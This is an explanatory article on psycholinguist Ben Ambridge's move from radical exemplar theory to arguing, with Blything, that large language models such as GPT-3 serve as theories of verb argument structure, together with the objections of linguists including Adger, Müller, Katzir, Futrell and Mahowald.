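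The other argument is that people are sensitive to details that an abstraction would discard. For instance, they do better with subject–verb–object sentences that have "he" as the subject and "it" as the object, and with a repeated word when the second pronunciation closely matches the first. This shows that people keep a good deal of detail, but it doesn't rule out that they also store abstractions, and most of the commentators' objections are based on that possibility.

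### Three objections

The journal *First Language* published the article with commentaries. In *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, David Adger, a linguist at Queen Mary University of London, argued that analogy between the surface forms of sentences gives wrong answers. His example, "Anson kept the picture in the shed", can mean that Anson stored the picture in the shed, or that he held on to a picture that was in the shed. A learner who knows how "Jill liked the picture" relates to "Which picture did Jill like?" would conclude by analogy that "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" also has both meanings, but it can only be about where he stored the picture.

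Adger explains this by structure. In the reading where Anson holds on to the picture, "in the shed" is part of the larger noun phrase "the picture in the shed", and English speakers cannot form a question about something inside a larger noun phrase in that way. The same restriction rules out "\*Which shed did Anson keep the picture that was in?" The two cases differ in wording and slightly in meaning, so a learner has to see that they have the same structure. An exemplar theorist would still have to explain why speakers do not extend the question to its missing meaning. Replying that people have never heard it used that way is not enough, because the model is supposed to explain how speakers go beyond what they have heard.

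Adger's other example is "My neighbour's friend's mother's cat's tail got hurt". Children do not hear more than two possessors in a row, yet adults know there is no fixed limit. Adger argues that knowing this requires the abstract knowledge that a noun phrase can contain another noun phrase.

A different objection comes from syntactic priming, the tendency to reuse the structure of a recent sentence. Ambridge's explanation was that a recently heard sentence is easier to retrieve and so has more influence on the next one. In *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena*, Messenger, Hardy and Coumel (2020) list findings that this doesn't explain:

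- Rare structures cause more priming than common ones. If priming depended on having many stored examples to draw on, the opposite should happen.
- Priming is stronger when the two sentences share a word, but this extra effect soon fades, while the effect of structure alone lasts.
- People with amnesia so severe that they cannot form new conscious memories still show priming.
- Bilingual speakers carry a structure from one language to the other, even between Korean and English, which have little in common on the surface.

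The evidence from amnesia is less damaging to Ambridge's account than it looks, because he could say that speakers store examples in some other kind of memory. The bilingual evidence is harder for him to explain. If a Korean sentence affects the form of an English one, something other than the words must connect them.

Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020), in *Abstractions are good for brains and machines*, questioned Ambridge's use of neuroscience and computer science. They described an experiment in which monkeys sorted images that blended cats and dogs in different proportions. Most of the recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex responded to particular images, while neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to the category. The prefrontal neurons responded similarly to two very different cats, but differently to two similar images on either side of the line between cat and dog.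 This is only indirect evidence about grammar, but it makes it hard to argue that abstractions are biologically implausible.

Schuler and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the computation needed to compare a new sentence with a lifetime of stored examples, on every feature that might matter, each time they speak. They add that deep neural networks, the most successful language technology, compress their training data and form abstract classes, and are not designed to keep an accurate record of each example.

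### "You're all right, and I've changed my mind"

In his response to the commentators, *Abstractions made of exemplars or 'You're all right, and I've changed my mind'*, Ambridge (2020) concedes that the choice between examples and abstractions is "something of a false dichotomy". He still holds that people store all the utterances they hear, apart from what they lose through inattention, decay and interference. But he now accepts that, to use language, they also represent these utterances at several levels of abstraction.

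He takes the idea from neural networks for language, such as BERT and GPT-3. These networks have many layers. The early layers represent a word more or less as itself, and later ones increasingly reflect its context. "The dog" and "a cat" can end up with similar representations because they are used similarly in sentences, even though the network is never taught what determiners or nouns are. The abstraction comes entirely from the examples, which is what Ambridge means by "abstractions made of exemplars".

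This gives him a possible answer to Adger and to Messenger and her co-authors. If speakers represent sentences abstractly enough, "the picture in the shed" and "the picture that was in the shed" could look alike, and so could a Korean sentence and an English one. But Ambridge still doubts the categories linguists use, such as "determiner" and "subject–verb–object". He regards them as approximations that people can read, and thinks the real representations, in brains as in networks, are much less tidy. He also hoped the opposing sides could agree that "we were all right all along, just focusing on different levels of abstraction."

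The new position is much easier to defend than the old one but harder to test. A theory that allows both stored examples and every level of abstraction above them fits almost any result, unless it also specifies which level people use for which task. Neural networks show how abstractions can develop from examples, but the comparison is awkward because, as Schuler and her co-authors had already pointed out, networks do not keep all the examples. Ambridge and Liam Blything nevertheless later described a large language model as a working exemplar model.

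### Ambridge's position since 2020

The 2024 encyclopedia article presents evidence for both sides of the old dispute. When researchers ask children to describe actions with made-up verbs, as in "Big Bird is meeking Cookie Monster", most can't until about their third birthday unless they can fit the verb into a familiar frame such as "he's [ACTION]ing it". This favours constructivists. But when children only have to look at the picture that matches "the duck is meeking the bunny", some succeed before they are two, which favours generativists. Ambridge concludes that a theory has to explain both results. He also says that constructivists are not always clear whether people store a pattern such as subject–verb–object, or whether the term is just shorthand for a cluster of remembered utterances. He had tried to settle this question in 2019.

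Ambridge has been less conciliatory about inborn principles. In 2025 he returned with new data to the interpretation of pronouns, one of the five areas in the 2014 paper. In "Samuel kicked himself", "himself" must refer to Samuel, but in "Samuel kicked him" and "He kicked Samuel", the pronoun must refer to somebody else. Generativists have explained these facts with three "binding principles", A, B and C, which many of them consider inborn.

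In *Easy as ABC. Functional-pragmatic factors explain "binding-principle" constraints on pronoun interpretation* (2025), Liam Blything, Theakston and colleagues try to explain these constraints by what the speaker is likely to mean. (Ambridge's publication list mistakenly gives Blything's initial as "R.") "Himself" is longer and much rarer than "him", so a speaker who uses it must have a reason, namely to show that Samuel kicked Samuel. A speaker who says "him" presumably means someone else, because otherwise they would have said "himself". With practice, listeners make this inference automatically.

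Because both theories make the same predictions about these simple sentences, the researchers ran nine preregistered experiments on sentences whose grammatical structure stayed the same while the plausible meaning changed. Between 54 and 200 English-speaking adults took part in each. In the first, they read sentences such as "Tom asked Dave about himself" and moved a slider between "definitely Tom" (0) and "definitely Dave" (100). The average was 81 for that sentence and 17 for "Tom misled Dave about himself". Someone in Tom's position would usually ask Dave about Dave, but mislead him about Tom. Other participants rated how likely such events are, and their ratings predicted the interpretations.

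Principle C, as the researchers interpret it, should prevent "he" from referring to Isaac in "He was driving home when Isaac started indicating". On a scale where 100 meant "definitely Isaac", the average rating was 75. When the sentence ended with "started cooking" instead, the average fell to 1. People were also much less willing to take "he" to mean the man named later in the sentence if an earlier sentence had introduced another man.

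These large effects are difficult to reconcile with the strictest versions of the binding principles. They are less of a problem for modified versions, some of which allow "himself" to be either Tom or Dave and leave the choice to context. Blything and colleagues report that their statistical models account for an average of 47% of the variation in the ratings. Such figures normally include consistent differences between participants and between sentences, so plausibility and topic must explain somewhat less than half. All the participants were adults, so the experiments do not show how children come to interpret pronouns as they do.

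The researchers accept that no result of this kind could disprove an inborn principle, and that they tested only three types of English sentence. But they think generativists now need to show what the principles explain that plausibility does not, and they invite anyone with a counterexample to test it with them.

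## How did Ambridge come to argue that language models beat linguists' theories?

In June 2024, Ambridge and Blything published their paper on large language models (LLMs) in a special issue of *Theoretical Linguistics* marking the journal's fiftieth anniversary. They open by apologising for the "clickbait title" and defend a narrower claim, which covers only verb argument structure, or which sentence structures each verb allows. They argue that LLMs are the best theories so far of how speakers learn and represent this. They call LLMs far from perfect and accept that traditional theories may do better in other areas of linguistics, though they see no reason to think that verbs are a special case.

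### From hand-built models to GPT-3

Ambridge had been publishing computational models of verb use since 2016, for Balinese causatives, Mandarin passives and the languages in CLASS. The models predicted people's ratings well but needed a lot of preparation, including training examples counted by hand.

To work out how strongly "made the man laugh" preempts "\*laughed the man", a researcher has to count how often "laugh" occurs as a transitive causative, which is harder than it sounds. It isn't obvious, for example, whether "She laughed him out of town" counts. "Drop" is harder still, because people drop balls, prices, hints, their guard and players from the squad. Ambridge and Blything add that ratings depend on the rest of the sentence. People prefer "The magician's spell vanished Lisa" to "The magician vanished Lisa", and "The dictator disappeared his enemies" sounds better if "disappear"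 clearly means "kill". They think preemption is unusually precise for a theory stated in words, but researchers have to make all these decisions before they can get numerical predictions from it.

The exemplar debate pushed Ambridge in the same direction. In 2020 he had already used neural networks to explain how abstractions could come from stored examples. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, he says that papers like his own radical exemplar article "are the problem, not the solution". He says that article only sketched what a successful theory would look like, whereas an LLM is an exemplar model that exists and runs. He uses the term exemplar model loosely here, and the paper puts "storing" in quotation marks.

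He was also getting closer to computer science. His publication list, *Professor Ben Ambridge, Psychology, University of Manchester*, includes a 2021 conference paper called "Crazy New Idea: A Computational simulation of childrens language acquisition". The final CLASS report, on CORDIS, mentions Siri, Alexa and self-driving cars as technologies that might benefit from research on language learning. It also links to a computer science paper and a BBC story when discussing whether AI systems can incorporate real-world meaning, a question then attracting wide attention. The report notes that the CLASS models did incorporate it, whereas the systems Ambridge was defending two years later had learned from text alone.

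Two other researchers directly influenced the 2024 paper. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi circulated a manuscript called "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, reports that Piantadosi proposed that models such as GPT-3 are serious theories of human language, and much better ones than generativists have produced. Ambridge and Blything adopted Piantadosi's argument that a scientific theory need not be intuitively understandable. They took their method from Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, who had used GPT-3 to rate phrases like "a beautiful five days".

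### Four criteria for a good theory

Philosophers of science do not agree on what a theory is, so Ambridge and Blything propose four informal criteria. A good theory explains most of the known facts, predicts what will happen in new cases, and makes testable predictions. It also uses theoretical constructs, such as force in physics or constructions in linguistics, which are defined by their place in the theory and usually cannot be observed.

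By these criteria, they say, existing theories do "pretty well". Many linguists assume that speakers store with each verb the number of participants it takes. This explains why "\*Someone laughed the man" is wrong, and it also applies to sentences nobody has said before. But no one has worked out such a theory in enough detail to calculate how much worse one bad sentence should sound than another. The case for LLMs therefore depends mostly on numerical precision, which is not one of the four criteria. The fourth criterion is a problem for LLMs, because the paper compares the patterns inside a network to constructions but does not identify any pattern that functions as one.

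### The test on causatives

Ambridge and Blything tested text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They first gave it practice with a five-point acceptability scale. Then they gave it pairs of sentences described as accounts of the same event, such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark", and asked it to rate one of the two. The sentences and the human ratings, which came from 48 students at the University of Liverpool, were taken from the 2020 study.

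| What they compared | Correlation with students' ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for one causative over the other | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| Periphrastic causatives ("made the dog bark") | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Transitive causatives ("barked the dog") | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

The preference score is a verb's rating in the transitive causative minus its rating in the periphrastic one. Subtracting removes anything that affects both sentences equally, such as a dislike of rare verbs, so Ambridge and Blything consider this score the cleanest test. They also report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.80 for these scores, which means that GPT-3's scores and the students' scores place a random pair of verbs in the same order about nine times out of ten.

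Those are impressive figures, but Ambridge and Blything did not run a rival model on the same sentences. In a rough comparison with the 2020 results, GPT-3 did much better than the discriminative learning model (about 0.75), but only somewhat better than Japanese speakers' ratings of the events (0.85), a single measure based on the verb semantics hypothesis. GPT-3 therefore beat a traditional idea about meaning by less than the paper's title suggests, although its predictions did not require anyone to rate the verbs' meanings first.

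GPT-3's ratings may also reflect earlier work on these verbs. Linguists have discussed sentences like "\*Someone laughed the man" for decades, and Ambridge's team had put the 2020 materials and data online. The training text may well have included such discussions, and could have included the 2020 ratings themselves. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

Invented verbs reduce the problem, because nobody has written about them. Ambridge and Blything ran an informal test with three, defined as laughing, falling and disappearing in a particular way. OpenAI had by then withdrawn text-davinci-002, so they used the similarly named davinci-002. It had no training in following instructions and could not easily produce ratings, so they measured surprisal, which shows how unexpected a word is:

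surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word's surprisal is 3 if the model gives it a probability of one in eight, and 1 if the probability is one in two. The researchers converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. On this scale, the preference for the sentence with "make" was 75.47 for disappearing, 75.64 for falling and 75.49 for laughing.

All three preferences are in the right direction, but the test is weak because it included no invented verb for an action like rolling or breaking, which should allow the transitive causative. A general bias towards "make" would have produced the same result. The similarity of the three figures also suggests such a bias, since people's preference in the 2008 experiment was strongest with the laughing verb.

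In another footnote, Ambridge and Blything suggest that LLM judgments may already deserve to replace human ones as the gold standard, because it is unclear why 48 students should count for more than millions of English speakers. If so, agreement with those students would be poor evidence that the LLM is right. GPT-3 is also old technology now, and other researchers cannot repeat the main test because text-davinci-002 is no longer available.

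### Is a model a theory?

Ambridge and Blything expected readers to ask where the theory was, and answered that "the model is the theory". Its computer code specifies every detail of how it works. Before publication, an anonymous reviewer objected that English speakers also give reliable ratings and nobody calls them theories. Ambridge and Blything replied that engineers made hundreds of decisions about how an LLM should learn, and that different decisions would have made its ratings match people's better or worse. Those decisions, they say, are a theory of language acquisition, and nobody made any such decisions about human speakers.

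This did not satisfy Stefan Müller, a linguist at Humboldt University in Berlin. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, defines a theory as a set of statements that describe and explain some part of reality, which people can use to build models. He accuses Ambridge and Blything of confusing the code with the trained network. Engineers understand the code, but what the network does also depends on a vast amount of text, and nobody can follow it in detail. Müller imagines a perfect replica of a human brain, which could rate sentences just as the Liverpool students did. He would call it a masterpiece of engineering, but not a theory of language. The reply to the reviewer partly anticipates this example, since people would have built the replica too. Müller answers that its builders would need a theory of brains, which is not the same as a theory of language.

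He is right about the confusion. The code could learn from French or from records of chess games, and nothing in it distinguishes "laugh" from "roll". But it is a general claim about language that this kind of learning, given enough text, is sufficient to discover which verbs sound wrong in the transitive causative. Researchers can test that claim, and it could be false. It seems reasonable to call it a theory of how people might learn the restrictions, even if it doesn't specify what the restrictions are.

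### Prediction without explanation

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, had objected in 2023 to Piantadosi's version of the argument. He and Danny Fox then wrote a critical note for the same issue as Ambridge and Blything's paper. In the passage that Müller quotes, they say the best theories distinguish what speakers know from how they perform, and what is correct from what is likely. They think LLMs can't be a scientific theory at all without these distinctions. Müller agrees that LLMs are not theories, but he thinks this argument goes too far. Many linguists who study language use reject the distinction between knowledge and performance, and he considers their theories bad, but still theories.

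To illustrate the confusion of likely continuations with correct ones, Katzir asked ChatGPT to continue "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are" over "destroys", although only "destroys" agrees with "duck". He expected later models to do better on such examples, but argued that their judgments would still be based on likelihood.

A sentence's likelihood can be a misleading guide to whether it is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, report that an older model, GPT-2, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common, so they recommend comparing sentences that differ as little as possible. The preference scores in the causative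 test roughly meet this standard, since they compare two sentences that have the same verb and describe the same event. Katzir's objection is therefore weaker against this test than against LLMs in general.

A more serious complaint is that a model may predict well without explaining anything. Ginsburg (2025) quotes Fox and Katzir's view that an LLM's achievements are of no scientific interest "unless these observations bear on theory selection". Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, likewise says that science aims to explain, not to approximate surface frequencies. Ramchand (2025) also denies that LLMs are a rival theory that should replace earlier ones.

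Ambridge and Blything's answer came before all three of these, and before Fox and Katzir's note. They were replying to earlier critics who said that nobody knows what LLMs are doing. Following Piantadosi, they argue that language is too complex for any successful theory to be intuitive, just as nobody can give an intuitive account of why an oxygen molecule hits a particular spot on an eyeball. But physicists have general laws about gases even though they can't follow each molecule, and the verb semantics hypothesis is also a general explanation. GPT-3's ratings are more precise, but they do not show whether they result from preemption, entrenchment or meaning, three factors Ambridge had spent some fifteen years trying to separate.

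Researchers can investigate that by experimenting on the models. Müller suggests this in a footnote, where he describes LLMs as subjects that never tire and need no ethics approval. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) applies the idea to passives and compares its models with ratings that Ambridge and colleagues had collected for 475 verbs. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports causal evidence of preemption in LLMs, using English datives and 50,000 human choices between the two dative constructions.

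*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) examines causatives. The researchers counted how verbs are used in CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children. They had an LLM choose natural combinations of subject, verb and object for periphrastic causatives, then changed each sentence into its ungrammatical transitive counterpart. The study is closer to the question behind Ambridge's experiments than a correlation with ratings, because it concerns which statistics lead a model to avoid the error.

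### Too much text and too little world

Children hear far less language than LLMs are trained on. Müller cites Piantadosi's own estimate that the difference is at least a few thousandfold. Katzir argued in 2023 that a model of human learning should reach human-like knowledge from a human-sized amount of language, and that current LLMs did not. Ambridge and Blything cite him and accept that this is a problem. They suggest that LLMs may not need so much text, or may need most of it to pick up knowledge of the world. They admit that LLMs might fail if they had to learn from something more like a child's experience.

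In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) reviews evidence that models can learn hierarchical sentence structure even from amounts of text comparable to what children hear. This makes the objection less decisive, but the correlation of 0.92 came from a model trained on vastly more text, so it does not show that a model trained on a child-sized amount would rate causatives equally well.

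LLMs trained only on text also lack grounding, the connection between words and things in the world. Müller's example is that people know, without being told, that a nail hammered into a wall is horizontal and one hammered into a floor is vertical. He is surprised that constructivists in particular should overlook this problem, and cites Ambridge's textbook with Lieven among the works that say children need meaning and an understanding of what others intend.

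Ambridge and Blything had tried to answer this objection a year earlier. They point out that few people learn "abdicate" by watching a monarch do it, and that blind children learn what "see" means. In both cases, learners must rely on how other people use the word. They accept that human learners need some grounding and that LLMs would probably benefit from it, but say no traditional theory can get from sights and sounds to numerical predictions about verbs either. Their examples show that people can learn some words mainly from other words, but not that anyone could learn a whole language that way, because someone learning "abdicate" already knows about kings and giving things up.

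### Ambridge's more modest claim in 2026

Although Mahowald supplied the method for the GPT-3 test, he does not share Ambridge's conclusion. He and Richard Futrell, a language scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argue that LLMs are useful as model systems and as evidence that approaches based on language use can work, but that they do not replace linguistic theory. They also doubt that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a good way to find out what it has learned.

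Lupyan (2025) gives some support for the method in *Large language models have learned to use language*. Models trained only to predict words seem unable to give explicit judgments about grammar, although their surprisal scores reflect grammaticality. They appear to gain this ability after a little further training, even on examples that include no such judgments. Text-davinci-002 had some training of this kind, so its ratings may well have drawn on what it had learned from predicting words, as Ambridge and Blything assumed.

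Other replies were much more hostile. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call LLMs "useless for linguistics", partly because they can learn "impossible" languages, such as English with its words in reverse order. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) say that LLMs often learn such languages as easily as real ones. If so, a model's success with English verbs is weaker evidence of how children learn, because the same model might have learned rules that no child would.

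In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a response to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) dispute the evidence. They say every impossible language in a study they co-wrote was harder for the models than English. They add that people in another experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real one, so it isn't clear that humans would pass this test either.

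Ambridge wrote one of the 25 commentaries, and his argument there is more modest than his 2024 one. He now presents LLMs as an existence proof that a learner can acquire a productive grammar from individual utterances, without starting from abstract rules or categories. He says their lack of grounding and their need for implausible amounts of text do not matter for this purpose.

An existence proof does not have to be a theory, so Müller's main objection no longer applies. But generativists say that children hear too little language to learn grammar without inborn help, and a system that has read thousands of times more than a child hears does not disprove this. It is also unclear what kind of structure the networks learn. Futrell and Mahowald see LLMs as a success for accounts based on language use, but allow that the models may have developed the kinds of structure that generativists describe.

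Ambridge also thinks LLM developers could learn from research on children, who connect words with what they see and do, use language to communicate, and start with very limited memory. He hopes this might reduce AI's environmental impact, though he admits this is more a pipe dream than a reality. In the same commentary, he calls LLMs a disaster for intellectual life and the environment, worries about their effect on jobs, and says he would uninvent them if he could. Beyond these remarks, he does not appear to have published anything on AI safety or governance.
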